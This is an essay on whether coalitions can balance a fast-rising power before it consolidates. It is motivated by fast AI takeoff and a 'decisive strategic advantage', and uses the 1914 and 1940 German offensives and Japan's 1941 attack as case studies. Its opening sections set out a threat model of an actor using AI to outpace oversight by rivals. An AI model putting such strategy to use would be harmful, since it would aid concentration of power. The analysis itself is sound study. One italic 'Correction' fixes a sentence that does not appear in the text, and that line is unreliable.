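# Can opponents respond in time to a fast-rising power?

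## Why the speed of the response matters

Balancing is action by others, alone or together, to stop one actor from becoming dominant. The term comes from international relations, where the standard examples are states. McCallion (2024), in *Grand Strategy*, a paper for the think tank Defense Priorities, distinguishes internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own capabilities, from external balancing, in which states form alliances. Regulators also balance when they sue a company that controls too much of a market, as do parliaments when they vote down presidents who seek powers the constitution doesn't give them. Balancing is part of the reason no state, firm or person has come to dominate the world.

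Balancing takes time, and people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have a particular reason to ask how much. If AI does the research that improves AI, progress could feed itself, which is usually called an intelligence explosion. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it is called "fast" or "slow" depending on its length. In a slow takeoff, everyone else has years to catch up, regulate, ally or fight. In a fast one, a company or government could in principle go from slightly ahead to out of reach while its rivals were still arguing about what was happening. It could then have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a technological or other advantage large enough for complete world domination. People disagree about whether AI leads really grow that way. But the worry also applies outside AI, and there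 is historical evidence on it. If the reaction of rivals is what prevents domination, does it still work against an actor that moves faster than they do?

Balancing against a rising power succeeds when the response lag is shorter than the time to consolidation. Response lag is the time from the rising power's first move to the first response strong enough to stop or reverse it. A diplomatic protest ends the lag only if it works. Consolidation is the point after which opponents can no longer reverse a gain without sacrificing more than they are willing to.

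A leading power can consolidate its lead even while its opponents still outweigh it on paper. According to a contribution to the special issue *World Out of Balance* (2011), the European Union, China and other powers together could have mustered enough economic strength to balance the United States in the 2000s, but they did not. China and Russia reached no formal agreement, and the European opponents of the Iraq war held one widely mocked "chocolate summit" just after the fall of Baghdad. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, the political scientists whose book gave the issue its title, argue that the United States was so powerful that counterbalancing it would have required the other major powers to give up more than they were willing to.

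### How often balancing works

Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of the balance of power, held that hegemony (dominance by one state) leads to balance, and has done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". European history fits this well. ACOUP's *Collections* (2023), a historian's blog series, lists coalitions against the Habsburgs in the 1500s and early 1600s, France in the early 1700s, Britain later that century, France again after the Revolution, and Germany after its unification. Between 431 and 338 BC, Greek cities balanced against Athens, Sparta, Thebes and Macedon in turn, but failed to stop Macedon. The kingdoms that followed Alexander also balanced against one another until Rome became dominant in the second century BC.

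Those last two failures are less unusual than European history alone suggests. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, the source of Waltz's remark above, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) collected eight case studies from premodern and non-European systems, including Assyria, Rome and ancient China, where one power came to dominate. They concluded that much of the conventional wisdom "does not survive contact with non-European evidence". Part of their objection is that scholars built the theory to explain modern Europe, so more evidence from modern Europe cannot show that it holds anywhere else.

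Whether opponents balance against a rising power also depends on geography and motive. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared alliances within Europe with alliances in the global maritime system over five centuries. Balancing was frequent in Europe and much rarer at sea, where a greater concentration of power led to fewer and smaller coalitions against the leader, and to more and larger alliances with it. They argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. A company that leads in AI seems to me more like the British navy and merchant fleet than like Napoleon, because it grows mainly by selling things, at least at first, and its customers have reasons to help it grow.

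*Correction: in the paragraph above, the sentence beginning "For AI this seems" came out garbled. It should read: "For AI the maritime record may be the closer match: a company that leads in AI grows mainly by selling things, at least at first, and its customers have reasons to help it along."*

Balancing also works as a deterrent, because a would-be conqueror who expects to face a coalition may never start. Speed weakens this deterrent too, because an actor who expects to finish before the coalition forms has little to fear from it.

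### The stages of a response

Opponents have to notice a power's rise, interpret it, decide to oppose it, agree on a joint effort, mobilise, and act, and coalitions lose time at every stage.

It is often easy for opponents to notice a rising power, but growth by doubling makes it harder. An actor that starts at a tenth of its opponents' combined strength and doubles steadily until it matches them spends about 70% of that time below half their strength, when it looks like a problem for later.

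Interpreting what a rival does can take far longer than observing it. In 1984 General Motors and Toyota opened a joint car plant in California called NUMMI, which let General Motors watch Toyota's production system from the inside. Richards and Rivera, in *The OODA Loop and Lean*, quote a reporter who found that General Motors didn't take the lessons seriously for 15 years.

States face a harder version of this problem because the rising state whose intentions they must judge has reasons to mislead them. Savic and Shirkey (2017), in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, trace all balancing to a commitment problem, meaning that the rising side cannot bind itself to behave well once it is stronger. A rising state will declare peaceful intentions whether or not it means harm, because it doesn't want a coalition against it. Even an honest declaration offers limited reassurance, since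 governments change their minds or lose office. Southeast Asian states would have little reason to balance against China if it could irrevocably renounce its claims in the South China Sea, but China could always go back on such a promise.

Savic and Shirkey conclude from their formal models that states trying to balance against a rising power have more trouble with uncertainty about its capabilities than about its intentions, which public debate dwells on. If so, AI is a hard case, because satellites can count tanks but cannot show what a model in a data centre can do.

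A state must then decide whether to balance now or wait. Balancing is certain to cost money now, while the harm it averts lies in the future and might never arrive. Waiting saves money today and may bring better information. Much realist writing on the 1930s blames buck-passing, which means leaving another state to bear the burden of resistance. Savic and Shirkey find that states are more likely to postpone balancing than to pass the buck, but they use the 1930s to illustrate their models, so the cases are not an independent test. The distinction matters when a power is rising fast, because nobody acts in time if every state postpones, whereas a state that passes the buck leaves open the chance that another will.

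Domestic politics also delays the response, partly because a government that fears for its survival has priorities other than rearming. Schweller (2004), in *Unanswered Threats*, uses the term underbalancing for cases in which states fail to recognise a dangerous threat, choose not to react, or respond in "paltry and imprudent ways". Fragmented states, whose leaders are constrained at home, are the most likely to underbalance. The book-length version of *Unanswered Threats* says the response depends on whether elites agree about the threat, how cohesive elites and society each are, and how vulnerable the government is.

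When states respond together, each member must go through this same process. An alliance may also require a state to settle with old rivals and make concessions to them. Each government can instead hide, which Savic and Shirkey define as recognising the threat and deliberately doing nothing, or bandwagon, which means siding with the challenger for protection or spoils. Internal balancing avoids the negotiations but leaves one state to counter the threat alone.

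Counter-mobilisation, the gathering of people, money, weapons or legal powers for a response, comes last. Goodwill does little to speed it up, because even a government that has decided to respond must first train recruits or pass a statute.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose an actor's strength doubles every D months and its opponents respond after L months. By then the actor has grown by a factor of 2^(L/D). If it started at a fraction r of their combined strength, it matches them after D × log₂(1/r) months.

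An actor with a tenth of the coalition's strength needs about 3.3 doublings to draw level. That takes 40 months if its doubling time, D, is 12 months, and 10 months if D is 3 months. If the coalition takes 24 months to respond, the slower actor will have doubled twice and reached 40% of the coalition's strength, so the response comes in good time. The faster actor will have doubled eight times and reached about 26 times the coalition's strength.

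These figures assume that the coalition stands still, which is rarely true. If the coalition's own strength doubles every C months, the actor's relative strength after t months is r × 2^(t/D − t/C). When C equals D the exponent is zero, and the actor stays at a tenth however long the coalition dithers. Other combinations fall in between:

| Actor doubles every | Coalition doubles every | Months to parity | Actor's strength after 24 months (coalition = 1) |
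|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | never | 40 | 0.4 |
| 12 months | 24 months | 80 | 0.2 |
| 12 months | 12 months | never | 0.1 |
| 3 months | never | 10 | 25.6 |
| 3 months | 12 months | 13 | 6.4 |
| 3 months | 6 months | 20 | 1.6 |
| 3 months | 3 months | never | 0.1 |

The outcome therefore depends on the gap between the growth rates, and so on whether the opponents can get whatever makes the actor grow. They also have to get it early. If a coalition stands still for 24 months and only then matches the actor's growth, the ratio stays at its month-24 level, which is 40% for the slower actor and 26 to 1 against the coalition for the faster one. To undo that lead, the coalition would have to grow faster than the actor.

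Under the formula, disunity also brings parity sooner. If members with half the coalition's strength stay out, the actor needs one fewer doubling, and parity comes D months sooner. That is a year for the slower actor and three months for the faster one, so against the faster actor, a three-month delay hurts the coalition as much as losing half its strength. Defection has a larger effect than abstention. If a fifth of the coalition's strength goes over to the slower actor and grows at that actor's rate, parity comes after 17 months instead of 40.

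The calculation shows why a response time that was adequate against one rising power can be useless against another. Its numbers are not forecasts, because strength is not one quantity and no real actor doubles forever. Reaching parity is also not the same as consolidating power, since opponents may give up long before parity, as the American case suggests, or keep fighting long after it.

### Boyd's loop

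This report has so far treated the lag as fixed, but the American fighter pilot John Boyd (1927–1997) thought a fast opponent could make it longer. Boyd taught aerial tactics in Nevada and spent his retirement reading military history to find a general explanation for why some sides win. He published almost nothing, and his ideas survive mostly in briefing slides, which were published as a book two decades after his death.

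*A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018) describes a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. A person observes their surroundings, then orients by interpreting the new information in light of their inheritance, culture and previous experience. They then decide on a course of action, which amounts to a hypothesis, and test it by acting. The results feed back into observation. In Boyd's final sketch, from 1995, orientation also guides observation and action directly, so a practised pilot can often act without an explicit decision.

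*The Essence of Strategy* (Richards, 2017) summarises acting inside an opponent's loop as changing the situation faster than the other side can work it out, and then changing it again. The opponent keeps responding to circumstances that no longer exist. Boyd wrote of compressing one's own time while stretching out the adversary's, until the adversary over-reacts to some things and under-reacts to others. One of his examples is the Mongol campaign of 1219–1220 against Khwarazm, in Central Asia. The Mongols were outnumbered, but they moved in widely separated columns and spread terror and propaganda ahead of them. Their enemy had little information except rumours and could not tell where the main force was.

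Speed therefore helps a rising power both by shortening D and by causing confusion that lengthens L. If the faster actor above could extend its opponents' lag from 24 months to 30, it would have about 102 times their strength instead of 26.

Yet Boyd ranked orientation above speed. He called it "the most important part" of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Richards and Rivera report that he noted next to a passage in a book about the car industry that the Japanese were "totally inside Detroit OODA loop". He attributed this to their wider orientation, since they understood how Americans thought while the Americans did not understand them. He also warned that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative end in chaos on one's own side. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, reads Boyd the same way and worries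 that machines that speed up the whole cycle may crowd out the human judgement at its centre.

The established power can be the faster side. In 1981 Yamaha announced that it would overtake Honda as the world's largest motorcycle maker. Over the next eighteen months Honda introduced 113 new models to Yamaha's 37, and Yamaha publicly gave up. Richards used the episode in a 1989 briefing as an example of operating inside a competitor's loop. It is equally an example of successful balancing, though Honda was a single firm and had nobody to consult.

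### Does the loop describe states and coalitions?

Boyd's admirers and critics agree that the popular version of his theory is too crude. INFORMS (2010) gives it as "the shorter OODA loop always wins" and calls it an over-simplification. It is harder to tell whether even the careful version applies to a government as well as to a single pilot, let alone to thirty governments.

Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, doubts that the loop's emphasis on speed applies to strategy. The loop was originally applied to a duel between two pilots in similar aircraft, with few inputs and a clear objective. A strategic operation involves many people, each on a loop with its own pace, and every connection between them adds a possible point of failure. Greenwood and Hoffman, in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, concede much of this even though they are retired Marine officers who admire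 John Boyd, the loop's creator. They write that strategy is collective and deliberative, and depends less on fast decisions than on identifying the right problem. They propose a different cycle for it: discovery, design, decision, and dissemination with monitoring.

The four-step loop of noticing, interpreting, deciding and acting has no separate steps for reaching agreement with others or mobilising, where coalitions lose much of their time. The need for these steps could help or hurt a fast actor. Boyd borrowed from the Chinese strategist Sun Tzu the advice to disrupt an enemy's alliances, and a quick series of moves can do that by giving each ally a different reason to hesitate. But a coalition has no single decision-maker to confuse, so members that the first blow does not reach can keep recruiting and building while the others panic.

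Boyd's own evidence points in the second direction. One of his slides lists twelve successes and five failures among blitzkrieg campaigns, the fast armoured offensives of the Second World War and after. It counts Russia in 1941 as a success but Russia in the winter of 1941–42 as a failure. Germany repeatedly got inside its opponents' loops and still lost the war, because the opponents it had disoriented but not forced out of the war had time to mobilise. *The Weakness of OODA* (2021), published by From the Green Notebook, makes the general point that many tactically superior forces win their engagements and then lose wars.

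Another objection is that people observe, interpret and act at the same time. The British officer Jim Storr calculated that if those steps ran in sequence, a division needing 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out would have a loop of at least 36 hours, yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted much faster. Governments in a coalition can likewise start to rearm while they are still negotiating, so the lag may be much shorter than the sum of its stages.

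Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, reports that critics consider Boyd's OODA loop too vague to test, while defenders reply that Boyd meant it as an analogy for how commanders think, not as a tested model of war. The reply is fair to Boyd, but it limits how the loop can be used. The analogy can suggest how a fast actor might lengthen its opponents' lag, but it can't be used to estimate by how many months or to establish whether the effect holds for a coalition at all.

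Responding quickly also carries risks for the responders. Daniels observes that quicker decisions are not necessarily better, that the best moment to act may not be the earliest, and that haste magnifies the damage from bad information. A coalition that mobilises at the first sign of growth will sometimes mobilise against a power that meant no harm, and may turn it into an enemy. One way to avoid this trade-off is to plan in advance. American planners worked for thirty-five years on War Plan Orange, the plan for defeating Imperial Japan. A pre-arranged response goes further by fixing the trigger and the procedure beforehand, so that little remains to be decided during the event. This only helps if the event resembles the one the planners had in mind.

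## Germany's defeat of France in 1940

Germany defeated France in six weeks in May and June 1940. Germany had fewer divisions in the west than its opponents (135 against 151), and its tanks were inferior to the best French ones. The Allies (France, Britain and the smaller countries that Germany also attacked) had several chances to stop the offensive, but usually missed them by hours or a day.

### From the Ardennes to the Channel

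Germany attacked the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg on 10 May. The French and British had expected this and sent their best mobile troops north into Belgium, but the attack there was a diversion. The main German force drove through the Ardennes, a hilly forest further south, towards the river Meuse at Sedan. The French general staff had calculated that an attacker would need five to nine days to get through the forest and at least two weeks to reach the river, but the Germans reached it in 57 hours.

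The French general André-Gaston Prételat had predicted this almost exactly. In 1938 he ran an exercise in which the "German" side attacked through the Ardennes, and he estimated that the attackers would need 60 hours to reach the Meuse and another day to cross it. The defenders lost so badly that officers wondered whether publishing the result would damage morale.

On the afternoon of 13 May, after eight hours of bombing, German infantry began to cross the Meuse at Sedan in rubber boats. Tanks followed the next morning. Their commander, Heinz Guderian, drove west, although his superiors wanted him to wait for the infantry divisions marching behind. On the evening of 20 May one of his divisions reached Abbeville, near the Channel coast, which trapped the Allied armies in Belgium against the sea. Ships took about 338,000 soldiers from the beaches and harbour at Dunkirk by 4 June. The Germans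 then turned south against the rest of the French army, and France signed an armistice on 22 June.

### Why French orders and reserves arrived late

The most damaging delay came from a wrong belief about where the main German attack would fall. *Trying Not to Lose It* (Shuster, 2023) describes three versions of the Allied commander Maurice Gamelin's plan to advance into Belgium. In the first, much of the French Seventh Army waited in reserve near Reims, roughly 100 kilometres from Sedan. Later versions moved that army to the northern end of the line, and the last, from March 1940, sent it as far as Breda in the Netherlands because Gamelin wanted to add ten Dutch divisions to the Allied total. Gamelin's subordinate Alphonse Georges objected that the change took away his reserves and that the main German attack might come in the centre. When British Prime Minister Winston Churchill asked in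 Paris on 16 May where the strategic reserve was, Gamelin replied that there was none, according to the Wolfson History Prize's *The Fall of France*.

Gamelin's belief had been correct until a few months earlier, as the first German plans put the main attack through Belgium. The Germans changed them after January 1940, when an aircraft carrying some of the plans came down in Belgium. The French did not notice the change. In March French intelligence reported bridging equipment and then growing numbers of tanks opposite Luxembourg, according to Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail*, an unsigned history of the battle. But French intelligence had even more reports pointing to an attack through Switzerland, and no senior officer had the job of relating intelligence to the plans. On the morning of 13 May, hours before the Germans crossed the Meuse at Sedan, French intelligence still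 thought the main attack was in central Belgium.

Even after the Germans broke through, the French misjudged where they were heading. Georges expected them to turn south-east, behind the Maginot Line, the fortifications along the German border, and he placed his reserves to meet that move. The Germans went west instead, where there were almost no troops to stop them.

French commanders also received news slowly. Between 1923 and 1939 the French army spent 0.15% of its budget on communications equipment, according to Small Wars Journal's *A Policy of Defeat*. It relied on field telephones and couriers, which suited its doctrine of "methodical battle", with senior officers directing each step from the rear. Gamelin's command post had no radio, as Weapons and Warfare's *The Weygand Plan* notes. North of Sedan, troops under Erwin Rommel first crossed the Meuse before midnight on 12 May. The French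 corps commander there did not hear about the crossing until 7 a.m. the next day, and the army commander above him did not know how serious it was until that evening.

At Sedan the German bombers destroyed none of the French bunkers and caused only 56 casualties. But they cut the telephone cables, most of which lay in the open, and the noise terrified the defenders. At about 7 p.m. on 13 May a false report spread that German tanks were approaching the village of Bulson, behind the front. Much of the French 55th Division fled, abandoning its heavy guns. The first German tank crossed the Meuse about twelve hours later.

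The counterattack at Bulson shows how the French lost time. General Lafontaine, who commanded the 55th Division, was to attack with two infantry regiments and two tank battalions. He had a plan by 8 p.m. on 13 May but waited for an order to proceed, and spent much of the night looking for his superior. He issued his own orders at 5 a.m. His tanks, built to keep pace with infantry, took 75 minutes to cover the last two kilometres to the ridge at Bulson, and the Germans got there a few minutes before them. Half of Lafontaine's force then attacked alone, because the other half did not reach its starting line until 10:45 a.m., when the battle was already lost. Karl-Heinz Frieser, the military historian who wrote *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, thinks that a prompt attack by this small force would have thrown the Germans into crisis.

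Larger reserves did no better. Weapons and Warfare reports that Georges began sending an armoured and a motorised division towards Sedan on 11 May, but that they did not attack until the 15th. Further north, the French 1st Armoured Division set off at 1 p.m. on 14 May along roads full of refugees. The next morning it was still waiting for petrol, because its commander had put the fuel lorries at the back of the column. Rommel's troops came upon two of its tank battalions refuelling.

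The French government then replaced Gamelin with Maxime Weygand, which caused another two-day delay. On 21 May, a day after the Germans reached the coast, the British attacked at Arras with 88 tanks. The attack failed, but it alarmed German commanders enough that they held units back the next day in case it resumed. A larger attack several days earlier might have had a much greater effect.

The German high command was not especially quick either. It worried about Guderian's exposed flanks and ordered him to halt, but he carried on under the pretence of a "reconnaissance in force" (Jennings, 2024, *Maneuver and Breakthrough in 1940 France*). German officers learned to act on their commander's intention without waiting for detailed instructions. This habit gave them much of their advantage in what John Boyd later called the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Guderian could keep moving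 while his superiors made up their minds, whereas Lafontaine lost a night waiting for his own superiors to decide.

### The same bet in 1914

Germany had tried to win by speed before, in 1914, when it faced France in the west and Russia in the east. Its general staff planned to beat France in about six weeks and then move the army east by rail before Russia was ready. The plan is usually named after Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the general staff until 1906, though historians dispute what he intended and how closely his successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, followed him.

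Germany's gamble depended on mobilisation timetables. Every continental army had to call up its reservists, equip them and take them to the frontier by train. Staff officers had worked out the schedules years in advance, counting in days from the order to mobilise, so an enemy could estimate how long each country would take. The Germans expected Russia to be last because it had the longest distances to cover and the sparsest railway network.

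Germany began to mobilise on 2 August 1914 and invaded Belgium two days later. Russian forces entered East Prussia on 17 August, several weeks earlier than Germany had calculated. Russia had not finished mobilising, but it had promised France an offensive by about the fifteenth day, so it attacked with the troops it had. This pre-arranged response removed most of the delay Germany was counting on.

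The Russian invasion of East Prussia went badly. The two Russian armies had about 500,000 men against 210,000 Germans, but the Russians lost some 240,000, and by 14 September Germany had recovered all of East Prussia. Still, Moltke had taken about 47,000 men from the western front to defend it. They arrived too late for Tannenberg, the decisive battle in the east, and were missing from the advance on Paris. French and British forces stopped that advance at the Marne between 5 and 12 September, almost exactly six weeks after Germany began to mobilise.

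It is hard to know whether those men would have changed the result at the Marne. The pace of movement probably mattered more. The German right wing had marched several hundred kilometres on foot, away from its own railways, while the French commander, Joseph Joffre, could bring divisions from the eastern frontier to Paris by train. Joffre had misread the German attack, as Gamelin would in 1940. *The Sedan sector in detail* calls Joffre's mistake "equally disastrous" but points out that he had time to correct it.

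From 17 September to 19 October each side then tried to get round the other's northern flank. Neither succeeded before they reached the sea, so the fighting settled into trenches.

In 1940 Germany had two advantages that it had lacked in 1914. Hitler's pact with Stalin and the conquest of Poland had removed the threat in the east, so no second enemy army was due to arrive. About a dozen German divisions also now travelled in motor vehicles. The rest still walked and used horses to pull their supplies, but the coast was only about 240 kilometres from the Meuse, so lorries could keep the tanks supplied all the way.

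### Did speed win, or did a gamble come off?

Historians have long argued over whether France fell because of deep weaknesses in its society or because of particular mistakes in May 1940. Porch (2022), in *Case Yellow*, points out that panics like the one at Bulson are common in war and do not show that French soldiers lacked the will to fight. The Bulson panic was unusual because of its consequences. Even if the causes of the defeat were mostly military, it is unclear how much of the German victory came from speed.

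Shuster and Jennings both say speed played a large part in Germany's victory. Shuster writes that the German tempo kept the Allies from coordinating a response, though he blames their planning first. Jennings argues that an attack of this kind works only if it moves faster than enemy commanders can make decisions. He also credits the radios that let German tanks coordinate and the dive bombers that replaced slow-moving artillery, but adds that the French missed chances and the Germans were lucky.

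The risks that Germany took support the view that its attack was a gamble. The force heading for the Meuse moved in columns some 400 kilometres long on only four roads, where Allied bombers could have wrecked it. Germany kept no tank division in reserve. The historian Adam Tooze calculates that it massed 45 of its best divisions against 18 second-rate Allied ones in the Ardennes, which left 29 German divisions facing 57 Allied ones in the Low Countries and 19 facing 36 along the Rhine. Germany would have lost its advantage in the Ardennes if the Allies had moved some of their surplus divisions there. Frieser calls the campaign an "operational act of despair" by a country that expected to lose a long war.

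Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the 1940 campaign to argue that even a perfect intelligence could at most pick the best gamble. Weisiger writes that French and British generals could have cut off and encircled the attackers if they had understood the German strategy sooner and sent forces from the Low Countries towards the Ardennes.

The Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 accident or design* objects that a long chain of lucky accidents is implausible, and that danger and chance are part of every war. German preparations partly support this. The plan was a gamble, but the Germans had studied the weakness it relied on, which was that the Allies would react slowly. Before the high command adopted the plan, Ulrich Liss, an intelligence officer, played the Allied side in war games and reacted as slowly as he expected the French and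 British to. The results helped persuade Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, who had doubted the idea. Hitler also expected the Allies to lose time consulting one another, according to the University of Sydney's *Ernest May, 'Strange Victory'*, a discussion of the historian's book.

The German army's skill did not make its leaders confident. *The Cut of the Scythe* (Rothbrust, 1988) gives much of the credit for the victory to a superbly trained officer corps, but also records that the army's leaders opposed attacking in the west and even discussed getting rid of Hitler. Unlike in 1914, they had no plan for such an attack when he demanded one in September 1939.

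Weisiger is right that the Allies could have stopped the attack, but recognising the threat sooner might not have been enough. Georges sent reserves towards Sedan on the second day, and Lafontaine knew by the evening of 13 May where the enemy was, but both still acted late. The strongest Allied forces were about 240 kilometres away, and once they were fighting in Belgium they could not easily leave. To use them, Gamelin would have had to recognise his mistake within two or three days. An army in reserve near Reims would have given him more time.

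Germany's speed and Gamelin's misreading of the attack each mattered more because of the other. If Gamelin had guessed correctly, the German tanks would have met good French divisions at the Meuse, and their speed would have helped them much less. He would probably have had time to recover from his mistake if the Germans had advanced at the pace of 1914.

### Outpacing an army and outpacing a coalition

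Military writers distinguish three levels of war: the tactical (battles), the operational (campaigns) and the strategic (the war as a whole). Marinus (2021), in *Operational Art and Maneuver Warfare*, uses the Schlieffen Plan to illustrate German success in battles and campaigns alongside failure in strategy. Germany's 1940 campaign was far more successful, but its strategy also failed. It defeated the French army within weeks but surrendered in May 1945 to a coalition that had taken years to assemble.

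A fast attacker can defeat an army by reaching its headquarters and supply lines before it can regroup. To defeat a coalition, it must do this to each member before the others are ready, or persuade the remaining members to give up. Some French leaders wanted to fight on from North Africa, with the navy and the empire, but Philippe Pétain formed a new government in mid-June and asked for terms. Germany therefore consolidated its gains in France partly because the French government chose to stop fighting.

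The British cabinet debated in late May whether to explore peace terms and decided against it. Britain could keep fighting because the German tanks that had reached the coast in ten days could not cross the Channel, and an invasion fleet would have needed protection against the much stronger Royal Navy. Germany tried to win control of the air first and failed that summer. Most of the British army had escaped from Dunkirk, although without its heavy equipment, and supplies kept coming from the empire and the United States. The fall of France had also prompted the United States to rearm.

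The Soviet Union survived the German invasion of 22 June 1941 because it had room to retreat and time to call up new armies. In the first months Germany surrounded and captured Soviet armies on a scale larger than anything in France. But Moscow lay about 1,000 kilometres from the starting line, four times as far as the Channel had been from the Meuse. The roads were worse, and most German soldiers were still on foot. In August Halder wrote in his diary that the Germans had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had already counted 360. The Red Army stopped the Germans outside Moscow in December. Frieser thinks the victory over France had encouraged them to believe that beating the Soviet Union would be easy.

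Shuster criticises the Allies for entering the war with a strategy for avoiding defeat but no clear idea of how to win. This is fair for France, since the strategy needed the French army to survive for two years and the army lasted six weeks. The British version, from the spring of 1939, had three phases: defend while building up strength, bomb Germany and defeat Italy in North Africa, then go on the offensive in alliance with the United States. Britain broadly followed this plan, although it took nearly six years instead of the expected three and needed a Soviet ally that the planners had not counted on.

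## Japan's surprise attack in December 1941

On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. Unlike the opponents Germany struck in 1940, who had not yet worked out what Germany was doing, the United States had begun building a navy against Japan almost seventeen months before Pearl Harbor. That buildup is a large part of why Japan attacked when it did.

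### A navy due in 1943

Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and wanted the oil, rubber and tin of Southeast Asia, a region ruled mostly by European empires. The fall of France in June 1940 left those colonies weakly defended. It also frightened the US Congress into passing the Two-Ocean Navy Act, which President Franklin Roosevelt signed on 19 July. The act raised the navy's authorised size by about 70%, so that it could fight in the Atlantic and the Pacific at once. But large warships take years to build, and most of these would not be ready until 1943 or later.

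Japanese naval planners believed they needed a fleet at least 70% as large as the American one to have a reasonable chance in a war. In late 1941 Japan had roughly that. The planners expected the figure to fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944, because Japan had too little steel and too few shipyards to keep up.

Losing its oil imports gave Japan less time to act. In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, within bombing range of British Malaya. The United States responded by freezing Japanese assets, and American officials then refused to release any money for oil. Britain and the Dutch government in exile joined in. Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete embargo or his officials went further than he meant. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and its reserves would last roughly two years, or less in a war.

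The United States wanted Japan to leave China before it would sell Japan oil again, and the leaders of the Japanese army refused. Their alternative was to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Japanese planners thought they could not do this safely while the Americans held the Philippines, next to the tankers' route to Japan, and kept a fleet in Hawaii.

Attackers often believe they can deliver a knock-out blow if they strike within a window of opportunity, as an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, points out. The new navy gave Japan a date by which its window would close, and the embargo meant that waiting even that long would hurt Japan. Neither measure did much to protect the Pacific in 1941. Japan could therefore see a response coming well before the response could stop it, and had a strong reason to attack before then.

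The United States still had good reason to act, because Japan had been expanding for a decade and would have used American oil to continue. The American mistake was to threaten Japan's position so long before the ships that could have deterred Japan were ready.

### From Pearl Harbor to Midway

Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the Japanese fleet, opposed a war with the United States. In September 1940 he told Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe that he could run wild for six months or a year, but had no confidence in the second and third years. He still planned the Pearl Harbor attack, which was meant to cripple the American fleet while Japan conquered Southeast Asia and fortified a ring of islands around it. Japan's leaders hoped that the Americans would then settle for peace instead of fighting to retake the territory.

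Six Japanese aircraft carriers sent about 350 aircraft to attack Pearl Harbor in two waves. The aircraft sank or damaged all eight battleships there and killed about 2,400 people. They missed the American carriers, which were at sea, and left the fuel tanks and repair yards intact. The Americans eventually returned six of the battleships to service.

The advantage of surprise began to fade during the attack. James Wirtz, a scholar of intelligence, notes that the first wave seems to have suffered few casualties, but that Japan had lost 29 aircraft by the time the second wave left two hours later. His *Theory of Surprise* argues that surprise briefly removes the active opponent, so that an attack becomes a matter of logistics. A weak side can then attempt things it could never do against an alert enemy, but only until the enemy starts to react.

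Japan used the time gained by its surprise attack to seize American, British and Dutch territory in Asia. It attacked Malaya, Hong Kong and the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor. Hong Kong surrendered on Christmas Day, Singapore on 15 February 1942 and the Dutch East Indies in early March. The last large American force in the Philippines held out until May.

Yamamoto then tried to draw the remaining American carriers into a battle near Midway, an island north-west of Hawaii. American codebreakers had worked out his target and the approximate date, so three carriers were waiting for him. On 4 June 1942 American dive-bombers wrecked all four carriers he had sent, and the Americans lost one. The battle came 179 days after Pearl Harbor, near the short end of Yamamoto's estimate.

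All three American carriers at Midway had entered service before the war, so the victory did not depend on new ships. The Americans won because they had read Japanese messages, their pilots pressed on after heavy losses, and one group of dive-bombers found the Japanese carriers at a very good moment to attack. With less luck for the Americans, Japan's run of victories could have lasted longer, but Japan would still have had to face the fleet that American shipyards were building.

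### When American industry reached the front

The table compares the two countries' production. The carrier columns show how many large fleet carriers entered service each year, and the last two columns give new merchant ships in millions of gross tons.

| Year | Aircraft, US | Aircraft, Japan | Carriers, US | Carriers, Japan | Merchant ships, US | Merchant ships, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
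| 1940 | 12,804 | 4,768 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1941 | 26,277 | 5,088 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 8,861 | 1 | 2 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 16,693 | 6 | 0 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 28,180 | 7 | 5 | 9.3 | 1.7 |

The United States was already building five times as many aircraft as Japan in 1941. Japanese output then grew faster, rising from 19% of American output in 1941 to 29% in 1944. But Japan started so far behind that the annual gap still widened from about 21,000 aircraft to 68,000.

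These totals exaggerate what Japan faced, because much of the American production went to Europe. The carrier columns, however, understate it, because they leave out nine light carriers that the Americans built on cruiser hulls in 1943 and dozens of small escort carriers. Japan's five new carriers of 1944 were of little use, since it had lost most of its experienced pilots. An American submarine sank the largest of them, *Shinano*, ten days after it entered service.

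Japan needed merchant ships to carry home the resources it had gone to war for. American submarines sank those ships faster than Japan could replace them. By early 1945, Japan still held oilfields but could barely ship their oil.

American production took a long time to reach the front. Workers laid the keel of *Essex*, the first of a new class of fleet carriers, in April 1941. The ship entered service on the last day of 1942 and launched its first strike, on Marcus Island, on 31 August 1943, nearly 21 months after Pearl Harbor and just over three years after Roosevelt signed the naval act. If the Americans had passed the act only after Pearl Harbor and taken as long to get from there to the first strike, it would have come in January 1945. They would have hurried, but it's hard to see how they could have saved more than a year. In June 1944, at the Battle of the Philippine Sea, fifteen American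 fleet and light carriers fought nine Japanese ones.

The United States therefore took six months to stop Japan's advance in battle, and closer to two years to deploy a fleet that could reverse it. The Americans had begun counter-mobilising early, which provoked Japan but also spared them a longer wait for that fleet.

Japan never consolidated its gains. Its plan depended on the Americans deciding that a long war wasn't worth fighting, and the surprise attack made that decision much less likely. Congress declared war the next day with only one vote against. Some historians think Roosevelt would have struggled to get such a vote if Japan had attacked only British and Dutch territory. If they are right, the attack gave Japan six months of naval advantage but ruined its best chance of a settlement.

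### Why warnings fail

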